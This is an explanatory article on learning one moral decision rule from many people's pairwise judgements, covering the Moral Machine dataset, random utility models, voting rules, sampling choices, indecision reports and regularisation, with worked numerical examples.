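# Learning one moral decision rule from many people's pairwise judgements, and revising it as norms change

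## What it means to learn one moral rule from many people's comparisons

Some computer systems have to choose between outcomes that people regard as morally better or worse. One way to build such a system is to ask many people simple either-or questions and learn a rule for choosing from their answers. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and their collaborators set up the Moral Machine, a website where visitors answer such questions, to study opinions about driverless cars. For example, suppose a car's brakes fail. If it stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman, who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills its three passengers: a man, a woman and a boy. The visitor clicks on the outcome they prefer and goes on to the next scenario.

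A pairwise comparison shows someone two outcomes and asks which is better or should be chosen. One answer carries very little information, but thousands can support a rule that also applies to cases the questions didn't cover, such as a different mix of passengers or a car with four possible paths instead of two. Researchers have applied the same idea to kidney exchange and the distribution of donated food.

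### Why ask people at all

The usual argument for the method starts from the lack of agreed moral principles precise enough for a machine to compute with, which philosophers have failed to settle after centuries of argument. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, consider this the main obstacle to automating ethical decisions. They adopt a concession from earlier work on fairness in machine learning, that where nobody can state the true principles, we have to use society's agreed approximation. Ethicists cannot agree on that approximation either, so Noothigattu and colleagues propose to assemble it from ordinary people's opinions on particular dilemmas.

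Learning from comparisons is appealing partly because comparing two cases is much easier than stating a principle. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) make this point about judging language model outputs in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, and it seems at least as true of judging car crashes. Someone with no theory of how to weigh age against lawfulness can still say which of two accidents is worse.

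Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) give a different reason in *The Moral Machine experiment*. They argue that even if ethicists agreed on how driverless cars should resolve dilemmas, the ethicists' work would be useless if citizens rejected the solution and refused to buy the cars. This argument requires policymakers to know about public opinion but leaves them free to overrule it, as the paper makes explicit. In its data, the probability of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than that of sparing old ones, whereas a German government commission had proposed in 2017 to prohibit any distinction by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues conclude only that the commission would have to explain itself and expect a backlash the first time a car sacrificed a child, not that it should give way.

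The collected judgements might stand in for missing principles, in which case the merged answer is the decision, or they might measure what the public will accept, in which case the merged answer is one input among several. Noothigattu and colleagues mostly have the first use in mind, but their rule applies only after every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law has failed to settle it.

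*Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) suggests that the merged rule might even be morally better than any of the people behind it, because their idiosyncratic mistakes would cancel out. That works for mistakes that differ from person to person, but if most respondents share a prejudice, merging their answers preserves it, and adding more respondents from the same population does not help.

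### From proposal to working system

The idea developed over about two years. In *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems*, Greene, Rossi and colleagues (2016) considered people and machines that make decisions together. They asked whether a system could treat ethical principles as the preferences of one more "dummy" participant or would need to handle them separately, and they suggested that voting theory might already offer answers. They also warned that a system that only aggregates preferences may produce a result that follows no ethical principle, so they wanted hard constraints that no preferences could override.

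Greene and colleagues also noticed a practical mismatch between elections and the problems that interest AI researchers, which explains much of the later work. An ordinary election has many voters and a few candidates, each of them just a name on the ballot. In the AI problems, there can be a huge number of "candidates", and each is a combination of characteristics. Nobody can rank every possible car crash, so a system has to predict how a person would rank the crashes they have never seen.

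A year later, Conitzer and colleagues proposed describing each dilemma by its morally relevant characteristics, collecting human judgements on a sample of dilemmas, and training a model to generalise from them. For a car, these characteristics might include the expected number of deaths and who was at fault; for a kidney, the chance of rejection and the urgency of the patient's need. Because people will disagree, they also listed several ways to respond: adopt the values of one person or group, keep only the values that everybody shares, or use models of many people's values to cast votes on the options at hand.

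Noothigattu and colleagues then built a system of the last kind. The Moral Machine had been created to find out how people judge these dilemmas, and their new idea was to use the same answers to make decisions. Their design still reflects Greene's worry about principles. The system first applies legal and ethical principles wherever someone can state them, and uses the learned rule only when those principles don't settle the decision.

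*AllotNet* (2026), which presents a model of moral judgement for allocating humanitarian aid, names the Moral Machine system and the kidney-exchange work as its closest precedents.

### The four steps

Noothigattu and colleagues divide the work into four steps: collect comparisons, model each person, merge the models, and choose when a real case arrives.

Each outcome the rule can choose is called an alternative, and is described by a list of numbers called its features. In the opening dilemma, "stay on course" becomes a list with a 2 for elderly men, a 1 for elderly women, zeros for every other kind of person, and codes that mark the victims as pedestrians crossing illegally. The rule cannot take into account anything the list omits. The people who compare the alternatives are ideally stakeholders, meaning people whose judgements count because the decisions affect them or because they have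 a recognised say. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest collecting a few dozen comparisons from each.

People can compare the overall results of a policy as well as single accidents or patients. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, object to asking whether patient A should get a heart before patient B, because this mixes up what people want from a transplant system with the means of getting it. Their participants each answer about 40 questions comparing overall results, such as deaths on the waiting list, survival after transplant and equity between groups. A computer then searches for the allocation policy that best satisfies the merged preferences. Judged by those preferences, the current US policy achieves 66% of what a planner with perfect hindsight could have achieved, and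 the optimised policy achieves 95%. Because the optimised policy was tuned to the same preferences used to score it, the gap is evidence that the search works, but it doesn't show whether the participants' preferences were the right target.

The second step turns one person's answers into an individual model, a formula that predicts that person's other comparisons. In the simplest version, the formula gives every alternative $x$ a score by multiplying each of its $d$ features by a weight and adding up the results:

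$$s(x) = \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots + \beta_d x_d$$

The weights $\beta_1, \dots, \beta_d$ are what the computer learns, and the model predicts that the person will tend to choose the alternative with the higher score. ("Tend to", because people are not perfectly consistent, and the models allow for this by adding random noise to the scores.)

Suppose that one person's weights are −1 for each adult killed, −0.6 for each elderly person, −1.5 for each child, and +0.5 if the victims were crossing illegally. Staying on course then scores 3 × (−0.6) + 0.5 = −1.3, and swerving scores −1 − 1 − 1.5 = −3.5, so the model predicts that this person would have the car stay on course. In a case the person never saw, the car must kill either a boy who is crossing legally or two elderly passengers. The scores are −1.5 and −1.2, so the model predicts that this person would choose the death of the two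 passengers. The weights imply that one child outweighs two old people, even though the person may never have said or thought so. The method relies on such implications to judge new cases, and this is one way it can go wrong.

The third step is to merge many people's answers into one rule. In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways to do this. A developer can pool all the answers, regardless of who gave them, and fit one model to them. The developer can also keep a separate model for each person and use each one to cast a vote whenever a decision is needed, or combine the weights of the individual models into a single summary model. Noothigattu and colleagues use a summary model because a car with no brakes has only a fraction of a second to decide, which is too little time to consult more than a million models.

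The fourth step happens at runtime, the moment when the finished rule meets a real case and must choose. The theory here comes from elections. A preference profile is the collection of all voters' rankings of the alternatives at hand, and a voting rule is a procedure that turns the profile into a winner or a collective ranking. (A summary model still yields something like a profile. With noise in the scores, it assigns a probability to every possible ranking, and Noothigattu and colleagues read that probability as the share of voters who hold the ranking.)

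The choice of voting rule can matter a great deal when there are more than two alternatives. With only two, majority vote and the Borda count always agree. The Borda count gives an alternative one point for each alternative a voter ranks below it, then adds up the points over all voters. Suppose Ana and Ben prefer path $a$ to path $b$, and Chloe prefers $b$ to $a$. By majority vote, $a$ wins two to one. Under the Borda count, $a$ gets one point each from Ana and Ben, and $b$ gets one from Chloe, so $a$ again wins two to one.

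Now suppose that the car has two further paths, $c$ and $d$, and that the three people rank all four like this:

| Voter | 3 points | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $d$ |
| Ben | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $d$ |
| Chloe | $b$ | $c$ | $d$ | $a$ |

Path $a$ gets 3 + 3 + 0 = 6 points and path $b$ gets 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, so $b$ wins the Borda count, even though Ana and Ben still prefer $a$ to $b$ and only Chloe still disagrees. A defender of Borda would say that everyone ranks $b$ first or second, whereas Chloe thinks $a$ is the worst thing the car could do. A defender of majority voting would find it absurd that two paths with no chance of winning changed the result. They disagree about what a fair collective choice is, and more data about Ana, Ben and Chloe would not resolve that.

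### The Moral Machine data

The dataset behind the car system is unusually large, and researchers still use it. Baharav and colleagues, for example, tested ways of merging on it in 2026. Noothigattu and colleagues used 18,254,285 pairwise comparisons from 1,303,778 respondents, whom they call voters. The website kept collecting responses, and Awad and colleagues later analysed 39.61 million decisions by more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

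Each session has 13 dilemmas, which the website generates as Awad and colleagues describe in the supplement to their results. Two dilemmas test each of six contrasts: people against pets, higher against lower social status, women against men, young against old, fit against unfit, and more lives against fewer. The thirteenth is completely random. For each contrast, the website also varies whether the car must swerve or stay on course to spare a given group, whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. This makes about 26 million distinct dilemmas, not counting the random ones. Visitors can play as many sessions as they like, or leave in the middle of one.

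Each alternative has 22 features. One records whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, one records the legality of their crossing, and the other 20 count the victims of each character type, from "man" and "pregnant woman" to "male executive", "criminal", "dog" and "cat". Noothigattu and colleagues add a derived feature, the total number of characters, which brings the list to 23. (In a linear score the total adds nothing that the 20 counts could not already express, since shifting all 20 of their weights by the same amount has the same effect.)

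Although the data set is large, the average voter answered only about 14 comparisons, and the second step must estimate 23 weights for each voter. Noothigattu and colleagues concede that this may be too few comparisons for truly accurate models of individual voters. As a remedy, they point to later work by Richard Kim and colleagues, which assumes that individual voters' weights come from a common distribution, so that everyone's answers help to estimate each person's model. On the Moral Machine data, this technique predicted people's comparisons more accurately.

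### The same mathematics in language models

Developers commonly train language models with a single reward model, a function that scores possible responses. They fit it to human judgements about which of two responses is better, usually with the Bradley–Terry model. In that model, the probability that a person prefers response $x$ to response $y$ depends only on the difference between their scores, $r(x)$ and $r(y)$, as $1/(1+e^{-(r(x)-r(y))})$. Halpern and colleagues point out that fitting one score to the judgements of people with conflicting values is a way of aggregating their preferences, and the problems of merging moral judgements arise there as well.

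## Choosing whom to ask and what to compare

Before collecting answers, the developer has to decide whom to ask, what the questions will show and which replies to allow. Later steps can rarely make up for a bad decision at this stage. If the questions never mention a victim's chance of survival, the developer can't learn how much people care about it, however many answers they collect.

### Who gets asked

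Using volunteers is the cheapest approach. The Moral Machine's voters were people who found the website and chose to take part. Small payments also bring in respondents quickly. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a kidney-exchange study in which Rachel Freedman and colleagues learned weights for eight types of patient from 289 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money.

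Self-selection can reverse the majority's answer. Suppose a car must kill either its passenger or a pedestrian, and 80% of drivers would save the passenger but only 25% of other people would (the numbers are invented). If 70% of the volunteers drive, about 64% of the answers favour the passenger. In a representative sample of a country where 40% of people drive, only 47% of the answers would, so the majority would favour the pedestrian. Another million volunteers would make the 64% more precise but no closer to 47%. The developer could give drivers' answers less weight, but this works only if the website asked who drives, and if drivers who volunteer think like drivers who don't.

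A representative sample has its own drawback, which is that it counts people the decisions will hardly touch. That may not matter for cars, since nearly everyone uses roads. Patients waiting for a kidney, however, are such a small part of the population that their views would almost vanish in a national poll. Asking mainly the people affected gives them a real say, but then somebody has to decide who counts as affected and how much weight each group gets. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, treat a poll and a panel as different statistical problems. In a poll, a few hundred people's answers have to predict the views of millions. With a small panel of medical experts, say, the model only has to predict how those same experts would judge the next case. (Whether either group has the moral authority to decide for everyone else is a separate matter.)

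Even among the people affected, some can take part more easily than others. Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, interviewed parents in San Francisco, where families ranked public schools and an algorithm assigned places to satisfy the rankings as far as possible. Parents could choose among 72 elementary schools. To learn about them, they had to tour schools and search disorganised websites, which is much easier for families with time to spare.

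Language models cost less to survey than people, but their answers to moral choices can differ from people's. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) put 14 kidney choices to several models, 60 times each, and compared the results with people's answers. The models mostly sided with the human majority when the patients differed only in age or drinking. When the patients differed only in how many family members depended on them, some models favoured the patient with fewer dependents, unlike most people. The models' answers also varied far less than people's: 17% of the human answers were minority answers, compared with between 0.2% and 6% of each model's. The models rarely chose to flip a coin when they had the option, whereas people often did. Newer models may answer differently, but it isn't surprising that one model asked 60 times is a poor substitute for a divided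 public. Fine-tuning on a small set of human decisions narrowed the gap but didn't fully reproduce people's uncertainty, and it still requires human respondents.

### What the questions show

Two of the 13 dilemmas in a Moral Machine session set women against men. A respondent who thinks gender should play no part cannot say so on the website and has to pick a group. The fitting step then treats that choice as evidence about how much they value men and women. If nothing else in the two dilemmas guides them and they choose at random, there is a 50% chance that they spare the same gender both times and appear to have a clear preference. The effects of these random choices average out over a million people but remain in the individual models. The effect of a shared habit, such as sparing women when in doubt, would not average out.

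The same problem arises for profession and social status, since the characters include executives and criminals. Read broadly, the German commission's 2017 proposal to prohibit distinctions by personal features would remove most of the Moral Machine's list. A single count of people would replace all the human character types. The rule could still consider the number of pets, whether those in danger are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

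A developer who accepts the prohibition can leave the personal features out of the questions, or show them and ignore their weights afterwards. Leaving them out is safer. Suppose the questions show age, and elderly victims happen to be passengers more often than pedestrians. If the developer fits a model without age, part of people's willingness to sacrifice the old will appear as a weight against passengers.

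Respondents can still imagine a feature that a comparison leaves out. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, quote an interview from earlier work by Vijay Keswani and colleagues. The participant had to choose between a kidney patient who would live ten more years and had one dependent, and another who would live 20 more years and had none. The participant guessed that the dependent might be a child, and reasoned that ten years could determine whether the patient left behind a child or a young adult. A model fitted to such answers would give the same weight to any dependent, including a patient's elderly father.

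The Moral Machine's features also leave out probabilities and injuries short of death. A real car might have to choose between hitting a wall, which would probably break its passenger's legs, and swerving, with a 5% chance of killing a cyclist. The learned rule has no features to describe this choice. A developer could weight each victim by their chance of dying and use expected deaths, a feature Conitzer and colleagues had suggested. But this assumes that people regard one certain death as being as bad as a 10% chance of ten deaths, and none of the 18 million comparisons tests that assumption. Adding probabilities and injuries to the questions would test it, but the questions would be longer and there would be more weights to estimate from each person's few answers.

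### Letting people decline to choose

Most surveys of this kind force people to pick one of the two options. McElfresh and colleagues tested whether that matters by giving the same 15 kidney choices to two groups. The 60 people in one group had to pick a patient. The 62 people in the other could also choose to flip a coin, and did so in 275 of their 930 answers. The table shows how often each group favoured the patient most people preferred.

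| How the votes are counted | Majority patient | Minority patient | Majority share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced to choose | 751 | 149 | 83% |
| Coin allowed, coin flips dropped | 581 | 74 | 89% |
| Coin allowed, each flip split into two half-votes | 718.5 | 211.5 | 77% |

If people flipped a coin only when they saw no difference between the patients, their votes should have split evenly when they were forced to choose, and the majority's share should have been 77%. It was 83%, which also differs from the 89% found by ignoring the flips. Both differences were significant at the 1% level, though the test treats answers as independent and each person gave 15 of them. If the groups were otherwise alike, these figures suggest that people who would rather have flipped a coin sided with the majority about 71% of the time when forced. Many of them therefore probably leaned towards one patient but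 preferred not to act on it.

That reluctance can have large effects. McElfresh and colleagues found that when one patient has three drinks a week and the other has four, people forced to choose overwhelmingly give the kidney to the lighter drinker, but most would flip a coin if they could. A rule trained on the forced answers would nearly always give the kidney to the lighter drinker.

To find out why people decline to choose, McElfresh and colleagues turned several explanations from psychology and philosophy into formulas. Each formula gives one score to choosing patient $i$, one to choosing patient $j$ and one to flipping a coin. The probability of each reply is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of all three exponentials. In the formulas, $u(i)$ is the value the person places on patient $i$ getting the kidney, $u_n(i)$ is the part of that value due to feature $n$, and $\lambda$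 is a threshold that differs between people.

| Model | Score for choosing $i$ | Score for flipping a coin | The person tends to flip when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-δ | $u(i)-u(j)$ | $\lambda$ | the patients' values are close |
| Max-δ | $u(i)-u(j)$ | $2\lvert u(i)-u(j)\rvert-\lambda$ | the values are far apart |
| Min-U | $u(i)$ | $\lambda$ | neither value is high enough |
| Max-U | $u(i)$ | $2\min\{u(i),u(j)\}-\lambda$ | both values are high |
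| Dom | $\min_n\,(u_n(i)-u_n(j))$ | $\lambda$ | neither patient is better on every feature |

For example, suppose someone follows Min-δ with $\lambda = 1$. If the patients have equal value, the scores are 0, 0 and 1, and the person flips a coin with probability $e/(e+2)$, or about 58%. If one patient's value is higher by 3, the probability falls to about 12%.

McElfresh and colleagues then had 132 people make 40 choices each with the coin available. They set aside the 26 who never used it, fitted every model to half of each remaining person's answers, and tested its predictions on the other half. Min-δ, the usual assumption, predicted best for 29 of the 106 people, Max-U for 22, Max-δ for 11, Min-U for 8, the standard logistic model for only 5, and Dom for none. A small neural network was best for 30 people, but it overfitted so badly that for the typical person it did slightly worse than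 random guessing. With only 20 test answers per person, these counts are rough. Still, they make it unlikely that everyone means the same thing by flipping the coin, so a developer can't simply count each flip as half a vote for each option.

Questions that offer only two options may also reveal too little about how people disagree. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues, 2026) compares two populations that rank alternatives $a$, $b$ and $c$. In one, all six possible rankings are equally common. In the other, half the people rank them $a, b, c$ and half rank them $c, b, a$. Every pairwise vote is a 50–50 tie in both populations, so the totals cannot distinguish a mixture of views from two opposed camps. Asking people to pick the best of all three does distinguish them, because each alternative gets a third of the votes in the mixed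 population, while nobody picks $b$ in the divided one.

The information disappears when the developer adds up the answers. If the data show who gave each answer, the developer can detect the camps, because half the people in the divided population prefer both $a$ to $b$ and $b$ to $c$, compared with only a sixth in the mixed one. Ouaguenouni and colleagues also prove that pairwise totals are enough if the population follows the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to longer rankings. But that model cannot produce two opposed camps like these, so assuming it means assuming that no such camps exist.

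### When one person holds several priorities

People may struggle to choose because they care about several things and have no settled way to trade them off. Flanigan and Si model this by giving each respondent several priorities, each of which ranks complete decision rules, meaning instructions for what to do in every possible case. In their version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will hit one of two groups, and a person has three priorities: save as many people as possible (size), save members of their own family (family), and avoid placing a disproportionate share of the harm on protected groups (proportionality).

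Respondents can't judge proportionality from a single case, however carefully they answer, because it depends on whom the rule spares in all the other cases. Suppose the trolley must hit one of two strangers, one of whom belongs to a protected group. Proportionality favours sparing that person if the rule usually sacrifices members of the group, and sparing the other stranger if it usually spares them.

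Flanigan and Si illustrate the consequences with two goods and two recipients, $a$ and $b$. An egalitarian wants each recipient to get one good, so they would give the first good to $a$ if the second goes to $b$, and to $b$ if the second goes to $a$. These considerations are equally strong, so egalitarianism doesn't affect the answer when someone is asked who should get the first good. Suppose a person gives egalitarianism 99% of the weight and family 1%, and $a$ is a relative. Only family then affects their answers. A rule that fits those answers perfectly will give weight only to family, and will give both goods to $a$. By the person's own priorities, that rule scores 0.01, whereas giving one good to each recipient scores 0.995.

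Flanigan and Si prove that people who put quite different weights on such a priority would give the same answers when comparing single cases, so no algorithm can fix this using those comparisons. The proof assumes that respondents treat alike all the ways the rule might behave in other cases, which real people may not do. Someone who thinks that accidents already hit a minority harder might answer with that in mind, and their answers would then carry a little information about how much they value proportionality.

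But a trace can mislead too. Suppose a person dividing two goods thinks that $a$ should get 60% of them and $b$ 40%, and measures unfairness by adding the squared distances from those targets. Giving both goods to $b$ has an unfairness of 0.72, giving both to $a$ has 0.32, and giving one to each has 0.02. When asked about one good, the person considers both possibilities for the other. If the other good goes to $b$, choosing $a$ reduces unfairness by 0.70; if it goes to $a$, choosing $b$ reduces it by 0.30. Choosing $a$ is therefore fairer on average, so the person leans towards $a$ for each good. The computer learns to give both goods to $a$, although the person would much prefer an even split.

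Size and family do give an answer in a single case. The trouble with them is that they may disagree. For each priority $j$, let $\omega_j$ be its weight and let $\delta_j$, between −1 and 1, measure how strongly it favours outcome $y$ over outcome $y'$. Flanigan and Si add up the support for each side separately:

$$s^+ = \sum_j \omega_j \max(\delta_j, 0), \qquad s^- = \sum_j \omega_j \max(-\delta_j, 0)$$

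If the total $s^+ + s^-$ is below some threshold, the person is indifferent. If the total is high enough but the difference between $s^+$ and $s^-$ is a small fraction of it, the person is in conflict. Otherwise they have a clear answer.

Their example is a choice between a thousand strangers and the respondent's mother. Suppose size has a weight of 0.45, family 0.40, and proportionality, which contributes nothing here, the remaining 0.15. Support is then 0.45 for the strangers and 0.40 for the mother, a total of 0.85 and a difference of 0.05. With both thresholds at 0.25, the difference would have to reach 0.25 × 0.85 ≈ 0.21 to produce a clear answer, so the respondent is in conflict. When the trolley will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag, support is zero on both sides and the respondent is indifferent.

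The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the two sides, which is 0.05 in one case and 0 in the other. It therefore treats choosing between a mother and a thousand strangers as almost the same toss-up as choosing between a sandwich and a plastic bag.

The way people settle such a conflict when forced to choose affects what the computer learns. Flanigan and Si simulated 40 people, each with five priorities, who compared candidates for a scarce resource. They then fitted the Bradley–Terry model to the forced answers. When the simulated people had a clear preference, they answered as the model assumes, with some noise. Otherwise, they followed one of the habits in this table. The table lists the average loss and then the loss in the most damaging case, both as fractions of the difference in value between the best and worst available choices.

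| Habit when unable to decide | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a fair coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follow the heaviest priority that gives a clear answer | 1.1% | 17% |
| Choose the candidate most like oneself | 2.6% | 39% |

The learned rules usually chose well but occasionally made a very serious mistake. Their weights were off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error, which matters if anyone wants to use them to describe what the person values.

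Flanigan and Si then let the simulated people report that they couldn't decide, and used a model that could learn from such reports. With both thresholds at 0.4, the total error in the weights, which can be at most 2, fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions. After 100 questions it was 0.014, compared with 0.16 for forced answers that followed Bradley–Terry perfectly and 0.34 when undecided answers were thrown away. The reports help because "I can't decide" means that the two sides are nearly balanced or that the features at stake hardly matter, and either fact narrows down the weights. Separate replies for conflict and indifference made almost no difference to the speed of learning, so a single "cannot decide" button would be enough for that purpose.

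These gains come from simulated people who report their indecision honestly. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real respondents might press the button to avoid thinking, and when they made indecision extremely common in the simulations, ideal forced answers did better. Some evidence suggests that real indecision is widespread. The participant who worried about leaving a child behind said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Flanigan and Si examined 20 interview transcripts from the work by Keswani and colleagues, each covering three kidney choices, and found signs of indecision in 18, such as going back and forth or admitting difficulty.

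### Options and priorities that the designer left out

A "cannot decide" button is little help to someone who objects to all the options. Robertson and Salehi illustrate this with San Francisco's school assignment system. The district introduced it in 2011, hoping for diverse classrooms and fairer access to good schools, and voted in 2018 to redesign it because it had achieved neither. Families could apply to any school, but a distant one was of little use to parents without a car if no school bus went there. The district's African American Parent Advisory Council wanted high-quality programmes in poorer neighbourhoods, so that children wouldn't have to leave their communities. Families could not express that demand by ranking the existing schools. Robertson and Salehi add that giving every family its first choice would still have left the schools heavily segregated, because families' preferences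 were segregated.

The analogy with moral comparisons is imperfect because San Francisco parents were choosing for their own children, whereas respondents to a kidney survey judge what should happen to strangers. Self-interest probably distorts the respondents' answers less. Robertson and Salehi also accept that collecting preferences can work well when the participants have fairly equal power and resources. But their complaint about the limited options also applies to a kidney survey, where a respondent who thinks the hospital should recruit more donors can only say which patient should go without a kidney.

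One reply is to let people supply more than answers to comparisons. Robertson and Salehi suggest that families could weight factors such as distance and language programmes instead of ranking schools, and that the public could deliberate about which factors to include. Families could also comment on the algorithm's settings, such as whether siblings or neighbours get priority. Flanigan and Si propose that a computer first ask people to describe in their own words how the rule should behave, then ask them to explain some of their choices and add any new priorities to the list. It would translate each priority into a formula and use the comparisons to estimate the weights. Respondents could then check whether the list matched what they had meant. Flanigan and Si haven't tested this on people, and the translation could go wrong, since "treat groups fairly" might mean equal numbers of kidneys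 or equal chances of survival.

Comparisons of single cases would still not reveal how heavily a person weighs a priority like the egalitarian's, even once the computer has identified the priority. For that, people need to compare the overall results of whole rules, as participants did in the heart-transplant study by Zilberstein and colleagues. In 2014, for example, Matt Kasman, then a doctoral student, showed San Francisco school district officials simulations of a proposal to rank local students above students from underserved neighbourhoods. The simulations indicated that the proposal would hinder fair access, and the officials rejected it. Robertson and Salehi want families to have such tools too. But an assignment algorithm can only assign existing places, so parents who want better schools nearby have to take that demand to the district.

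### Choosing the next question

Flanigan and Si think it is realistic to ask each person for a few tens of comparisons, but that many tens or hundreds would be a burden. A developer can learn more from the same number of comparisons by choosing each question based on the previous answers. Suppose the developer wants to know, to the nearest percentage point, what risk of killing a pedestrian someone would accept to save a passenger from certain death. Asking about every percentage could take 99 questions, but starting at 50% and halving the remaining range after each answer takes at most seven.

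Halving only works for one unknown number and a perfectly consistent person, because a single inconsistent answer permanently rules out the half that contains the right value. Practical methods use probabilities instead. The program in Flanigan and Si's simulations keeps a collection of plausible weights for the person. Before each question, it draws 50 possible comparisons at random, estimates how much the answer to each would reduce its uncertainty about the weights, and asks the one that would reduce it most. It then raises the probability of the weights that predicted the person's answer and lowers the probability of the others.

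The number of questions this saves is less clear with real people and many features than the halving example suggests. Every program Flanigan and Si compared chose its questions adaptively, so the drop to about 25 questions measures what indecision reports add to adaptive questioning. They caution that the reports may help less when questions are chosen at random.

Adaptive questioning can also make the problems of forced choice worse. The most informative comparison is often one where the program can't yet predict the person's choice, and people tend to find these comparisons hardest. As indecision became more common in the simulations, the program that discarded undecided answers came to ask mostly questions that its simulated people couldn't decide. McElfresh and colleagues also note that the order of questions affects the preferences people express, and an adaptive survey gives everyone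 a different order. A developer can guard against this by asking everybody a few fixed questions and repeating some of them to test how steady the answers are, though each one offsets part of the reduction in questions that adaptive questioning allows.

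## Fitting a model to each person's answers

After someone has answered their comparisons, the developer looks for the weights that best explain the answers. The usual individual model is a random utility model, which adds random noise to each alternative's linear score, $\beta \cdot x$, and assumes the person chooses the alternative with the higher total. The noise accounts for slips, passing moods and whatever the score cannot express, and Flanigan and Si suggest that some apparent inconsistency comes from priorities about the whole rule.

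The noise distribution determines how the score difference, $t=\beta\cdot(x-y)$, becomes a probability. The Bradley–Terry model uses the logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-t})$. The Thurstone–Mosteller model, which Noothigattu and colleagues chose, assumes normally distributed noise and uses $\Phi(t)$, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$.

Suppose someone gives a kidney patient 1 point for each decade of life gained and takes off 0.5 for each daily drink, so $\beta = (1, -0.5)$. Patient $x = (2, 1)$ would gain two decades and has one drink a day, and patient $y = (1, 0)$ would gain one decade and doesn't drink. The scores are 1.5 and 1, a difference of 0.5. The person chooses $x$ with probability 0.62 under Bradley–Terry and 0.69 under Thurstone–Mosteller.

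That gap arises mostly because the two models use different units for the weights. Suppose a person chooses four times between patients who differ only by one decade of life gained, and picks the patient with more to gain three times. The best-fitting weight, which makes the predicted probability of that choice 3/4, is 1.10 under Bradley–Terry and 0.67 under Thurstone–Mosteller, but both models then predict the same behaviour.

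With more features, the developer finds the weights by maximising the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to all the person's answers together. If the person chose $X_j$ over $Z_j$ in comparison $j$, the Thurstone–Mosteller version is

$$\mathcal{L}(\beta)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log\Phi(\beta\cdot(X_j-Z_j))$$

The function $\log\Phi$ is concave, meaning that its graph never bends upwards. It stays concave when its input is a linear function of the weights, and a sum of concave functions is also concave. The log-likelihood is therefore concave, so a computer can climb towards its highest value from any starting point without getting stuck on a lower peak. The Bradley–Terry version has the same property. Because of this concavity, Noothigattu and colleagues could fit 1.3 million separate models.

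### How many answers are enough

To see how much data the method needs, Noothigattu and colleagues simulated voters whose true weights they knew. They generated noisy comparisons from those weights, fitted a model to each voter, and used the Borda count to choose a winner for the group. The table shows how often the fitted models and the true weights produced the same winner.

| Simulation | 30 comparisons per voter | 100 comparisons per voter |
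|---|---|---|
| 10 features, 20 voters, 5 alternatives | 84.3% | 92.4% |
| Same, with 40 voters | 89.3% | 94.9% |
| Same as the first, with 3 alternatives | 88.8% | 93.5% |
| Same as the first, with 20 features | 74.6% | 88.2% |

Doubling the number of features lowers accuracy considerably. Doubling the number of voters raises it, even though each voter's model is fitted to no more data, because errors in different people's models partly cancel. The percentages therefore measure the accuracy of the group's decision, not that of any one person's model. The simulated voters also behaved exactly as the model assumes, which real people may not.

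Noothigattu and colleagues report on a project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. Many stakeholders answered up to 100 comparisons each, and the models fitted to each person's answers predicted comparisons with roughly 90% accuracy.

The fitting method fails on the Moral Machine data, which has about 14 answers per voter and 23 features. The earlier example of a person choosing between patients who differ by one decade shows why. If that person picks the patient with more to gain all four times, then under Bradley–Terry a weight of 2 gives those answers a probability of 60%, a weight of 5 gives 97%, and a weight of 10 gives more than 99.9%. The probability keeps rising with the weight, so no finite weight maximises the likelihood.

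With one feature, a perfect fit exists only if the person is perfectly consistent, but with 23 features and 14 answers, one exists for almost any set of answers. Only 22 of the weights matter, since the total number of characters adds no information beyond the other features. A perfect fit needs $\beta\cdot(X_j-Z_j)$ to be positive for all 14 comparisons. Setting it to 1 each time gives 14 linear equations in 22 unknowns, which have a solution whenever none of the 14 differences is a linear combination of the others, even if the voter answered at random. Multiplying the solution by ten brings every predicted probability closer to 1, so the likelihood again has no maximum. There are also infinitely many perfect fits, pointing in different directions, and they can give different predictions for the next case.

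The formula that Noothigattu and colleagues maximise does not prevent the weights from growing without limit. A computer will still return finite weights because it stops optimising at some point, but their size depends on when it stops. If the developer then averages the weights across voters, those with the most inflated weights will count for more.

The standard fix is regularisation, which subtracts a penalty on large weights, such as $\lambda\sum_i\beta_i^2$, from the log-likelihood. The penalised log-likelihood always has exactly one maximum. However, the penalty pulls every weight towards zero, and a feature that never differed in a person's comparisons gets a weight of exactly zero. Zero is a poor guess about someone's view of, say, sparing children when nearly everyone else wants to spare them.

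### Borrowing from other people's answers

A better guess about a feature the person has hardly seen is what other people think of it, which is the idea behind the common distribution that Noothigattu and colleagues pointed to as a remedy. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, use a normal distribution shared by a group, such as the people of one country:

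$$\beta_i\sim\mathcal{N}(m,\Sigma)$$

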